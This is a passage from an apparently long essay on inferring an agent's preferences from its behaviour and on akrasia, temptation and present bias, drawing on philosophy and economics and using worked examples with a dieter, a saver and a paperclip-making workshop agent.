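If choices reveal preferences, the man who watches football instead of filing his tax return must have preferred football, as Franz must have preferred his desk. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that choices are often an acceptable guide to preferences, but they object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail. They ask whether an observer could infer both a person's values and their choice rule from behaviour.

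They call the choice rule a planner. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every state between −1 and 1, and returns a policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in every state, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the person would do. Even so, the observer can't work out *R*, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into *π*. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns *π*.

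Here are four explanations of the man's evening.

| Planner | Reward for football | Reward for filing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Watches football |
| Anti-rational: takes the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Watches football |
| Indifferent: watches football whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Watches football |
| Weak-willed: takes whichever act is more tempting tonight | 0 | 1 | Watches football |

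Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations for any policy. In the rational explanation, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, as Shah's utility function does. The anti-rational explanation reverses both the planner and the reward, and the two reversals cancel out. More generally, if a planner *p* with reward *R* produces some behaviour, so does the planner −*p* with reward −*R*, where −*p* treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour therefore has a counterpart that fits the same behaviour but in which the person wants the exact opposite.

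Simplicity doesn't rule out the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits contains what is needed to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations consist of that program and a few more instructions, so they are all close to the minimum. Reversing both signs also adds very little, so a sensible explanation and its reversed twin are about equally simple. Considering running time doesn't help either, since the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. One could invent a programming language in which the right explanation had the shortest code, but only by deciding beforehand which explanation was right.

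They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the simplest one. It has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

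Critics reply that the sensible explanation might be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, since that behaviour is complicated too. They add that a parallel argument would undermine physics. One could posit a void at the beginning of the universe and a law that lists every event since, yet most of us still expect a preference for simplicity to lead us to the real laws. The first reply weakens the conjecture. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because we have good reason to think the same laws would hold under different initial conditions, and much less reason to think a single reward function drives a person. It also doesn't address the twins. A pair of cancelling minus signs is harmless in physics because it changes no prediction, but a friend who wants to help the man with his taxes has to know which sign is right.

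People do judge each other's wants and weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. The anti-rational explanation implies that the man loathes football, yet looks up the kick-off time, gets home early and finds the remote control, all with great efficiency. We reject this because we assume that a person's skill mostly serves what he wants, which is surely reasonable but doesn't come from the evidence itself.

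An observer who knew the man's whole policy would make the same predictions whichever explanation they chose. Real observers have seen only a few of his evenings, and explanations that fit those evenings equally well can lead to different predictions about the next one. Bostrom's inference has the same weakness, because it uses an agent's goals to predict what the agent will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed.

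### Assuming particular weaknesses

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A program might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. Standard methods for inferring preferences treat departures from the best choice as random slips, so they count a slip repeated every day as a preference. The paper instead builds human weaknesses into the inference, allowing for false beliefs and for plans that change because people discount the future unevenly. In its model, a benefit *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* sets how steep the discounting is.

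The main example is Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she preferred the café, she should have kept walking. If she preferred doughnuts, she should have gone to a branch of the doughnut shop nearer to where she started.

Constant values can produce the whole walk, as this example with invented numbers shows. Let *k* be 1. A doughnut is worth 6 to Alice when she arrives, and a meal at the café is worth 14 one step after she arrives. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away, the other is 4, and the café is 6. At the start, the doughnut shops are worth 6/4 = 1.5 and 6/5 = 1.2, and the café is worth 14/8 = 1.75, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, the café is two steps away and worth 14/4 = 3.5, while a doughnut is worth the full 6.

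Economists call Alice naive because she expects to keep weighing the options as she does at the start. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program tests many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and type of agent, and uses Bayes' rule to find which make the observed walk likely. It allows for noise by assuming that the agent takes each act with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*α*EU</sup>, where EU is the act's expected utility. If *α* is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as *α* grows, the agent gets closer to always maximising. From Alice's walk, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts.

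Evans and colleagues then tested whether people reason in the same way. They showed 120 people either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. People rated giving in to temptation the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, who saw no earlier trips and did not know whether the walker had accurate beliefs, more often suggested that Alice was unaware of the nearer shop or liked the other one better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, which requires the utilities to fall within a narrow range.

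In a final experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and reach the café once, by Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. A version of the program without uneven discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The survey's margin of error was 7 points, so 54 per cent is not clearly different from an even split. Still, about half of the participants inferred a preference for the café even though the person had chosen doughnuts twice as often.

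The program can infer as much as it does because Evans and colleagues excluded anti-rational and indifferent planners from the possible agents. They also chose which weaknesses those agents could have. If Alice had forgotten where she was going, the program would have to attribute her detour to noise, temptation or one of the false beliefs it allows for.

### Evidence besides the choice

Under ordinary assumptions about people, we can often tell whether someone pursues a goal weakly or doesn't want it at all by looking at their plans and at what they do when the goal gets easier, as well as at their final choice. Suppose the man with the tax return sorts his receipts after dinner, clears the table and then turns on the football. His preparations would be pointless if he didn't care about filing. If a friend then arrives with the form already filled in and he signs it at once, that is also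 evidence that he places some value on filing. But he might still care more about football, so to show that he failed by his own standards, we need to know how he ranked the two.

Regret is more direct evidence of the ranking. If he goes to bed annoyed with himself for not filing, he probably thought he should have. But people can also express regret to look responsible. Someone who speaks warmly of the poor and gives them little might care about them and pursue their welfare weakly, or might only want others to think he cares. Knowing what he does when nobody is watching helps to tell which. Self-binding is harder to fake because it takes effort. Beth walks further to avoid the doughnuts, which she would have no reason to do if she thought it best to eat them.

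Evidence from inside an agent can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing as though he does. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense for both. If a program made her decisions, we could read it to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half.

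Reading the program settles the question only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. In the man's brain, we would look for a state that ranked filing his tax return above football and a separate process that selected football anyway. Finding that his brain represents the finished return would not be enough, because the idle forecaster in Shah's machine represents many outcomes that the machine does not value. The same caution applies to a utility function fitted to a language model's choices. To count as valuing the finished return, the state in the man's brain would have to make some difference to him, perhaps to the plans he makes or to how he feels when the match is over.

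## The dieter who eats the cake: acting against one's own judgement

Someone watching the man with the tax return could not be sure that he ranked filing above football, so the next example stipulates the ranking. A dieter choosing her lunch judges that the salad would be better than the cake, knows she can have either, and eats the cake. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether anyone can do this.

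The dieter acts against her own judgement only if that judgement is about which lunch is better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes Jimmy, who thinks dry Wheaties are healthier than chocolate mousse but picks the mousse because he still thinks it is the better dessert. His choice shows no weakness, because he weighed his values against each other and chose accordingly. The dieter also weighed her values and judged the salad better, but she eats the cake anyway.

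### Socrates and Hare

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that such a dieter is possible. He claims that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open to him will continue with his current one. On his view, if the dieter eats the cake freely, she must think at that moment that eating it is better, even if she said otherwise when she sat down.

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in 1952 by asking what evaluative judgements are for. He thought that they serve to guide conduct, so "I ought to eat the salad" must settle what to do, and only a command to oneself, such as "Let me eat the salad", can settle that. Anyone who sincerely accepts a command to herself carries it out when the time comes, if she is able to. So a dieter who eats the cake either couldn't have eaten the salad or didn't sincerely judge that she ought to. Hare's example of inability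 is Medea, whom he takes to be helpless against her emotions. His example of insincerity is someone who says she "ought" to do something and means only that most people would say she ought to.

Both kinds of person exist, but they don't seem to account for everyone. J. L. Austin imagines a college dinner with an ice-cream bombe cut into one segment per guest. He is tempted to take two and does, without snatching them or wolfing them down. He remarks that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse," and someone that composed could surely have taken only one segment.

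Hare thought the alternative to his view, that judging an act best has no special connection with doing it, was worse. If that were true, eating the cake would be no odder than noticing which stone in the garden is roundest and picking up a different one. The dieter's act does seem odder than that, so an account of akrasia has to explain why her act is puzzling as well as how it is possible.

### Davidson's three principles

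Donald Davidson attempted this in 1970, in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* His puzzle consists of three principles, each of which looks true:

- If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- If she wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
- There are akratic acts.

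The first two seem to rule out the third. Davidson conceded that nobody could prove akratic acts exist, but he found it "absolutely certain" that they do.

A utility maximiser satisfies the first two principles by construction. If it gives the salad a utility of 10 and the cake a utility of 6, those numbers represent both how good it judges each lunch to be and how much it wants it, so it eats the salad. A false belief can still lead it to eat a bad lunch, for example if it thinks a spoiled salad is fresh. But it cannot be akratic, because it never judges, as it eats, that another lunch would be better.

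To model the dieter, we therefore have to break either the link between judging and wanting or the link between wanting and doing. Davidson wanted to keep both, so he argued that the judgement the akratic person acts against is not quite the kind that the first principle covers.

Reasoning about what to do begins with judgements that are relative to some consideration. The dieter judges that the salad is better in light of her health and that the cake is better in light of its taste. She can then judge that the salad is better in light of everything she thinks relevant. This is still a judgement about what her reasons support, and she can make it without judging unconditionally that the salad is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her with Hercule Poirot, who can see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it, perhaps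 because he wants more evidence first.

Davidson applied the first principle only to unconditional judgements. The akratic dieter judges that the salad is better in light of everything, never draws the unconditional conclusion, and eats the cake, so all three principles can be true together. In MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes that use the same example, the eater acts only on the cake's deliciousness, when she should also consider her health, which matters more. She breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on all the available reasons, but she does not contradict herself. Her act is puzzling because she has a reason to eat the cake, its taste, but in her own judgement no good reason to eat it rather than the salad.

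Michael Bratman objects with the case of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam answers that he isn't stupid enough to think so: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." On Davidson's account, Sam can't have reached that conclusion. He must have stopped where Poirot stopped, yet nothing about him suggests that he is waiting for more evidence or has any doubt left. Davidson allows for some akratic acts but rules out the ones that most need explaining, for much the same reason as Hare. He thinks that what a person wants must match their settled judgement.

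Many later philosophers give up the first principle. Alfred Mele holds that a want can be stronger or weaker than the agent's evaluation of its object warrants, for instance because the reward is close at hand. This makes Sam easy to describe, but if the strength of a want has nothing to do with what the agent thinks of it, she may seem to be its victim, like Medea. Such an account has to distinguish a want that the dieter gives in to but could have resisted from one that she couldn't have resisted.

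### Broken resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. We call this man weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and succumbed each time, but not if he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop. He is akratic in both cases, because he acts against his own judgement.

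On this view, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution, which is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. Someone who drops her plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals to her is merely fickle. But if the dieter resolved at breakfast to have the salad because she knew the cake would tempt her, and then drops the resolution because the cake tempts her, she is weak-willed. Revising a resolution can also be reasonable. Holton's example is a resolution to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If the thirst turns out to be terrible, the person who persists is at fault.

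The dieter can therefore be weak-willed without being akratic. Suppose she persuades herself that one slice will do no harm and that the cake is the better lunch. She then acts on her judgement, as Socrates thought everyone does, but she has still given in to the temptation her resolution was meant to help her resist. Alison McIntyre points out a problem for anyone who thinks akrasia is always irrational and weakness of will is not: the dieter could escape the more serious charge by rationalising. McIntyre thinks it is usually better to break a resolution knowingly than to talk oneself out of it. This seems right, because a dieter who knows that she has failed is at least in a position to do better tomorrow.

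Holton at first claimed that "weakness of will", as ordinarily used, means only breaking resolutions. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, withdrew the claim after surveying how people use the phrase. Their results suggest that akrasia and a broken resolution each incline people to call someone weak-willed, that neither is enough by itself, and that it also matters whether the act is morally good or bad. Whatever the phrase means, the two failures are distinct. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, accepts this distinction but reverses Holton's order of importance, regarding akrasia as the basic failure and a broken resolution as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. That fits the dieter well, since she would not have needed a resolution if she could count on acting on her judgement at lunchtime.

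Resolutions matter to the choice rule because Holton denies that people simply act on their strongest desire. He rejects explaining a successful dieter's restraint by a further desire to be resolute, or by a belief that if she eats this slice she will never diet again, because resisting feels like a struggle rather than like one desire outweighing another. People's pulse and blood pressure also rise when experimenters ask them to suppress their emotions or thoughts. He concludes that willpower is a separate faculty, so two people with the same beliefs, desires and resolutions could act differently because one has more willpower.

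The measurements don't settle this, because a close contest between two desires might also be tiring. Holton concedes that it can be for someone faced with an attractive menu. Other researchers now treat self-control as a skill that doesn't have to take effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that the people who seem best at resisting temptation have formed habits that keep them from meeting it.

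### When the judgement is mistaken

So far the dieter's judgement has been right and her act wrong. Nomy Arpaly gives an example of the reverse. Emily has always thought it best to take a PhD in chemistry. As the programme goes on she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should persevere. In fact her talents don't suit the subject, and the students who thrive there are very unlike her. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. Arpaly holds that Emily acts rationally even though she cannot make sense of what she is doing. Quitting conflicts with her belief about what is best but fits most of her other beliefs and desires.

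Huckleberry Finn is an older example of the same kind. He believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he fails to do it. His judgement takes account of Miss Watson's supposed property rights but not his affection for Jim, so it doesn't reflect everything he cares about.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is faulty even though her act is good. She concluded that her reasons favoured staying, ignored that conclusion, and was lucky that it was wrong. One side may be assessing the act and the other how she arrived at it. Arpaly does not recommend akrasia as a policy, as the blog post *acting rationally* (2019) makes clear by quoting her. Such advice would be hard to follow anyway, because once Emily accepted that she should quit, quitting would no longer go against her judgement.

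Emily's case complicates the idea that an akratic agent values one thing and pursues another. If her values include the desires her judgement overlooked, then quitting fits her values better than her judgement did. Anyone who predicted her behaviour from what she thought best would have been wrong, and would have done better to go by how she felt on the way to the laboratory.

### What a menu is worth

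Economists have a simple model of temptation that keeps what a person thinks best apart from what tempts her. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, divide the decision into two periods. In the morning, before she is hungry, the dieter chooses a menu, which is a set of meals, perhaps by choosing a restaurant. At lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. Each meal *x* has two numbers. Its considered value *u*(*x*) is what it would be worth to her if it were the only thing on the menu, and *v*(*x*) measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu *A* is

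*U*(*A*) = max<sub>x∈A</sub> [ *u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*) ] − max<sub>y∈A</sub> *v*(*y*)

At lunchtime she eats the meal with the highest *u* + *v*. The last term subtracts the temptation of the most tempting meal on the menu, whether or not she eats it. If she does eat it, the two *v* terms cancel, leaving its considered value. If she eats something else, she gets that meal's considered value minus the difference in temptation between the two meals, which Gul and Pesendorfer interpret as the cost of self-control.

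Let the salad have *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and let the cake have *u* = 6.

| Menu | Salad, *u* + *v* | Cake, *u* + *v* | She eats | The menu is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | – | Salad | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Both, with *v*(cake) = 3 | 10 | 9 | Salad | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Both, with *v*(cake) = 5 | 10 | 11 | Cake | 11 − 5 = 6 |

When the cake's temptation is 3, she resists, and resisting lowers the value of her lunch by 3. When it is 5, she gives in and gets a lunch worth 6. In both cases she would be better off at a restaurant that served only salad. In the morning she should be willing to give up as much as 3 to avoid the cake in the first case and 4 in the second.

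An ordinary maximiser would pay nothing to have the cake removed. It values a menu by the best thing on it, so salad with cake is worth 10, the same as salad alone, and an extra option never makes a menu worse. The dieter can rationally want fewer options, because her ranking of menus obeys versions of the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down for lotteries. Gul and Pesendorfer add one more, Set Betweenness: if one menu is at least as good as another, the menu that combines them is no better than the first and no worse than the second. Salad alone is worth 10 and cake alone 6, and the combined menu is worth 7 or 6. They prove that a ranking of menus satisfies these axioms exactly when a formula of this form represents it.

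The dieter's choice of food is a poor guide to how well off she is. She switches from salad to cake when the cake's temptation reaches 4. At 3.9, she eats salad every day, and the menu is worth 6.1 to her. Her friend, whose cake has a temptation of 5, eats cake every day and gets 6. Above 4, more temptation doesn't lower the menu's value any further, because giving in takes no self-control. Resisting does take self-control, which makes the menu worth less to her, so the dieter who resists will spend money to keep cake out of the house even though she knows she wouldn't eat it.

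A version of the workshop agent shows how temptation can block an instrumental goal. With a tool that makes 20 paperclips a period, building the tool is worth 40 and producing at once is worth 30. Suppose that producing at once also has a temptation of 12 and building has none. Producing then scores 42 against 40, so the agent produces, even though building is rational by its own valuation. With both options open its prospects are worth 42 − 12 = 30, and with only building available they are worth 40. It should therefore give up as much as 10 to have the production line locked for the first period. A maximiser would have no use for the lock. Temptation thus also gives the agent a new instrumental goal, which is to have fewer options. This is a problem for any claim that power is useful to every agent, if power means having more options.

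### Akrasia, or maximisation again?

The dieter in this model eats contrary to her considered values, but it is not obvious that she is akratic. She maximises *U* when she picks a menu in the morning and *u* + *v* when she picks a meal at lunchtime. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, ask what behaviour we can explain by supposing that someone faces temptation but is otherwise a "standard rational agent", which is a fair description of the dieter.

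When the cake is in front of her and its temptation is 5, eating the salad gives her 10 minus 5 for the effort of resisting, which leaves 5. Eating the cake gives her 6, so the cake is the better choice and a sensible person would eat it. On this interpretation, she regrets that the cake is there but judges correctly that, since it is, she should eat it. Socrates could accept this interpretation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves describe the choice as an optimal compromise between considered value and the cost of self-control.

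But *v* can also stand for a pull that the dieter does not count as a reason at all. Her judgement is then given by *u* alone, which favours the salad by 10 to 6, and she eats the cake because her choice rule also adds in *v*. This makes her akratic and matches Mele's account, in which how strongly people want something can differ from how good they judge it to be. Sam's remark supports this reading too. He told his friend that it would be best to abstain, but if the unpleasantness of resisting explained his drinking, he should have said that abstaining would be so miserable tonight that he might as well finish the bottle.

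The two interpretations predict the same lunches and the same choice of restaurant, but they imply different advice for a friend sitting opposite her. If resisting really makes her 5 worse off, a friend who talks her into the salad leaves her with 5 when the cake would have given her 6, and would do better to ask the waiter to take the cake away. If *v* is only a pull, talking her into the salad leaves her 4 better off. The formula doesn't determine which interpretation is right, since Gul and Pesendorfer derive it from her ranking of menus. They also defend mindless economics, so they would be unlikely to support reading *u* as a judgement in her head.

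On either interpretation, the model helps with the worry about compulsion. When the cake's temptation is 5, the dieter gives in. If her doctor then tells her something that raises the salad's considered value from 10 to 12, the salad scores 12 against the cake's 11 and she eats it, so her craving was not irresistible. Gul and Pesendorfer also describe a limiting case in which self-control is so difficult that the agent always takes the most tempting option, whatever its considered value. Nothing the doctor said about the salad's value would change that agent's choice, and she is much more like Hare's Medea.

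This limiting case raises another difficulty, because the agent behaves exactly like someone who foresees in the morning that her preferences will have changed by noon. A person whose judgement changes is not akratic, because she does what she thinks best at the time. So when a dieter who would give in pays to avoid the cake, she may be guarding against akrasia or against a change of mind. A dieter who pays to avoid a cake she would have resisted gives better evidence of conflict, because if her preferences simply changed and she still chose the salad, the cake would do her no harm. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, accordingly call their model time consistent and contrast it with models in which people's plans reverse as the moment approaches.

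The dieter who resists always maximises *u* + *v*, so adding a third dish can never make her switch from salad to cake. In *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2015) argue that real inner conflict need not be so consistent, since the power to resist may depend on what else is available. Take the cake with a temptation of 3 and add a sundae with *u* = 0 and *v* = 6. In the original model the salad scores 10, the cake 9 and the sundae 6, so she still has the salad. Now suppose that the sundae weakens her resistance, so that every temptation counts one and a half times. The scores become 10, 10.5 and 9, and she eats the cake. No single ranking of the three dishes can make her choose salad without the sundae on offer and cake with it, just as no single ranking of apples explained Sen's polite guest.

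*Temptation–Driven Preferences* argues that Set Betweenness is also too restrictive. Suppose that a menu of salad and cake is worth 7, and so is a menu of salad and ice cream. The axiom then requires the menu with all three to be worth 7, although two desserts might well be harder to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may accumulate in this way, or occur at random, and say that they excluded such cases to stay close to the standard model.

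We could still describe even the worn-down dieter as a maximiser by letting her utilities depend on the whole menu, but as with the twitching robot, such a function would fit whatever she did. It would also lose two facts that the simpler model captures. The dieter has one stable opinion about salad and cake, and anyone who knew only that opinion would wrongly predict her lunch.

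## The saver who delays: present bias and self-binding

The dieter's conflict lasts only as long as it takes to order lunch, but a saver can be at odds with herself for years. In January she sincerely plans to start saving in March. When March comes, she would rather start in May, although her income and expenses are what she expected. She may always do what she thinks best at the time and still never save. Economists explain this by how people weigh the present against the future.

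### When plans survive

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best spending plan for the years ahead will keep to it if he is free to reconsider and nothing unexpected happens. The answer depends on why he gives some dates less weight than others. He might value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, a reason that holds equally in January and in August. Or he might give the day little weight in January because it is far off, and more as it approaches.

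This growth does no harm if the weights of all other future dates grow in the same proportion. Strotz proved that this happens only if each further period of delay reduces a date's weight by the same fraction. Someone who discounts this way and decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958 will still agree with the division in 1957.

The machine that gives each period's output half the weight of the previous period's is very impatient, but it pursues what it values. Suppose it could build a tool that makes 20 paperclips a period. In period 1 it values producing at 17.5 and building at 15, so it produces. One period earlier the values were 8.75 and 7.5, so it never planned to build.

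Human impatience seems to be different. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They think virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but most of us would put the work off when 1 April came. Their example rests on everyday observation, but Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, recounts that psychologists reached a similar conclusion from experiments, first with animals and later with people. They concluded that discount rates are high over short delays and low over long ones. The curve that Evans and colleagues used for Alice has this shape. With *k* at 1, a doughnut loses half its value when it moves from zero steps away to one, but only about 9 per cent when it moves from nine steps away to ten.

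Laibson replaces the curve with a simpler formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had introduced in 1968 in a model of how one generation cares about later ones:

*U*<sub>t</sub> = *u*<sub>t</sub> + *β*(*δu*<sub>t+1</sub> + *δ*²*u*<sub>t+2</sub> + …)

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's utility in period *t*, and *U*<sub>t</sub> is how it values its whole future from that period. The factor *δ* discounts at a constant rate, as before, and *β* reduces the weight of all later periods. If *β* is 1, the formula is ordinary constant-rate discounting, but if *β* is less than 1, the agent has a present bias and gives the present extra weight over all later periods.

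An agent with a present bias disagrees with its earlier self about how to weigh the same two dates. On Monday, it gives Wednesday *δ* times as much weight as Tuesday. On Tuesday, it gives Wednesday only *βδ* times as much weight as Tuesday.

### A plan to build, and what becomes of it

Suppose the workshop agent has a *β* of 0.4 and does not otherwise discount, so *δ* is 1. The tool again makes 20 paperclips a period. The agent considers its options in period 0, when it has nothing to decide yet, and again in period 1, when it has to choose.

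| Seen from | Producing is worth | Building is worth | The agent prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 0.4 × (10 + 10 + 10) = 12 | 0.4 × (0 + 20 + 20) = 16 | Build |
| Period 1 | 10 + 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 18 | 0 + 0.4 × (20 + 20) = 16 | Produce |

Building is worth 16 both times. Producing becomes more attractive because the 10 paperclips from period 1 count for 4 while they are in the future and 10 once they are available. So the agent plans to build but then produces, without having learned anything new, and ends up with 30 paperclips instead of 40.

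In period 1, the agent builds only if *g* exceeds 10 + 5/*β*, which is 22.5. In period 0, *β* reduces the value of both options equally, so the threshold is 15, the same as for the paperclip maximiser. When *g* is between 15 and 22.5, the agent plans in period 0 to build but doesn't build in period 1. The machine that halves each period's weight has almost the same threshold in period 1, 23.3, and makes the same choice when *g* is 20. To tell the two machines apart, an observer would have to ask them in period 0 what they preferred, or offer them a way to commit to a choice early.

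### Knowing about one's own bias

An agent may abandon its plans whether or not it expects to. A naive agent, like Alice on her way past the doughnut shop, believes it will keep its present preferences, while a sophisticated one, like Beth, predicts that they will change.

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the difference this makes with someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, and his *β* is a half. Without a bias he would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film. If he is naive, he compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts for only 2.5, and puts the report off. He reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and misses the best film. If he is sophisticated, he realises on the second Saturday that if he waits he will wait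 again, so he writes the report then.

Self-knowledge does not always help. Suppose he has no report to write, but has a coupon for just one of the four films. If he is naive, he skips the first two because he expects to hold out for the last, then gives in on the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second he would choose the film worth 5 over the one worth 8 a week later, which would count for only 4. He foresees this too, so on the first Saturday he sees the film worth 3, the worst of the four, because the one worth 5 a week later counts for only 2.5.

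In the three-period workshop, the naive and the sophisticated agent both produce, since they have only one chance to build. But suppose the workshop runs for 100 periods and the agent can build the tool in any of them. If it delays building by one period, it gains 10 paperclips now and loses 20 in the next period, which it discounts to 8. A naive agent therefore produces in the current period and plans to build in the next. It repeats this every period until too few remain for the tool to make up for the paperclips lost while building it, and then it drops the plan. It makes 1,000 paperclips, whereas it would have made 1,980 if it had built the tool in the first period.

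A sophisticated agent with the same bias builds in period 1. Working back from the end, it finds that if it waits now, it will wait once more before it builds. Waiting would gain it 10 paperclips today and lose it 30 over the next two periods, and it values those 30 as if they were 12 today. If the workshop ran for 99 periods, the same reasoning would lead it to wait once and then build. Strotz calls this strategy consistent planning, in which the agent rejects any plan it will not carry out and chooses the best of the rest.

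How much a present bias interferes with instrumental goals therefore depends heavily on whether the agent foresees its own future bias. In the long workshop, the tool nearly doubles output, and the paperclip maximiser would build it immediately. The sophisticated agent would build it within about one period of that. The naive agent always intends to build it but never does. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when an action's drawbacks come before its benefits, even a very small bias can severely harm a naive person, while a small bias harms a sophisticated person only slightly.

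### Paying to be bound

Strotz's other strategy is precommitment, in which the agent removes the later choice or attaches a penalty to it. In the three-period workshop, a sophisticated agent in period 0 expects to produce, which it values at 12. If a locksmith could shut down the production line for period 1, the agent would have to build, which it values at 16. It should therefore be willing to give the locksmith up to 4 paperclips immediately. It would also promise up to 10 paperclips from period 2 or 3, since in period 0 it values 10 later paperclips at only 4.

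A naive agent would pay nothing because it expects to build anyway. So a foreseen present bias, like temptation, gives the agent an instrumental goal that the maximiser lacks.

The lock also has to withstand the agent that bought it. In period 1 the agent prefers producing by 18 to 16, so it would give up to 2 paperclips to have the lock removed. Strotz begins his paper with the lines in which Odysseus orders his crew to tighten his bonds if he begs them to release him. He adds that we should expect people to regret their commitments when the time comes, since otherwise they would not have needed them.

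He bound himself by having his annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the tool will turn out to make only 12 paperclips a period. The agent gains 4 from the lock if the tool is good but loses 2.4 if it is poor, because it then has to build a tool that isn't worth building. The lock is now worth 2.4 on average, so the agent will give up less for it.

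Laibson points out that a contract to save is hard to enforce. The saver will later want to renegotiate it, and American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties meant only to deter people from breaking a contract. People can instead put their money into assets they cannot quickly sell, such as a house or a pension. Laibson compares these assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they pay well over the years but trying to get the value out at once brings a loss. At the end of 1994, such assets made up more than two-thirds of the 28.5 trillion dollars of domestic assets that American households held.

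That figure is weak evidence that people want to be bound, since they also buy houses to live in. But in Laibson's model, a saver can prefer an illiquid asset to a liquid one even when it earns no more. Bostrom's argument that agents will want resources does not distinguish between these two kinds of asset, though a sophisticated saver wants to be rich later and to have little cash available now.

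The formula may exaggerate how much people need locks. With a *β* of 0.4 and no lock, the workshop agent always produces when *g* is 20, however clearly it sees what it is giving up. Yet some people look straight at a temptation and resist it. *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, an article on the website Picoeconomics, argues that a good model must explain this and that Laibson's formula has difficulty doing so. It favours the original hyperbolic curve, although a model using that curve can no longer predict a unique choice from what a person has been offered before.

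### Experiments with commitment

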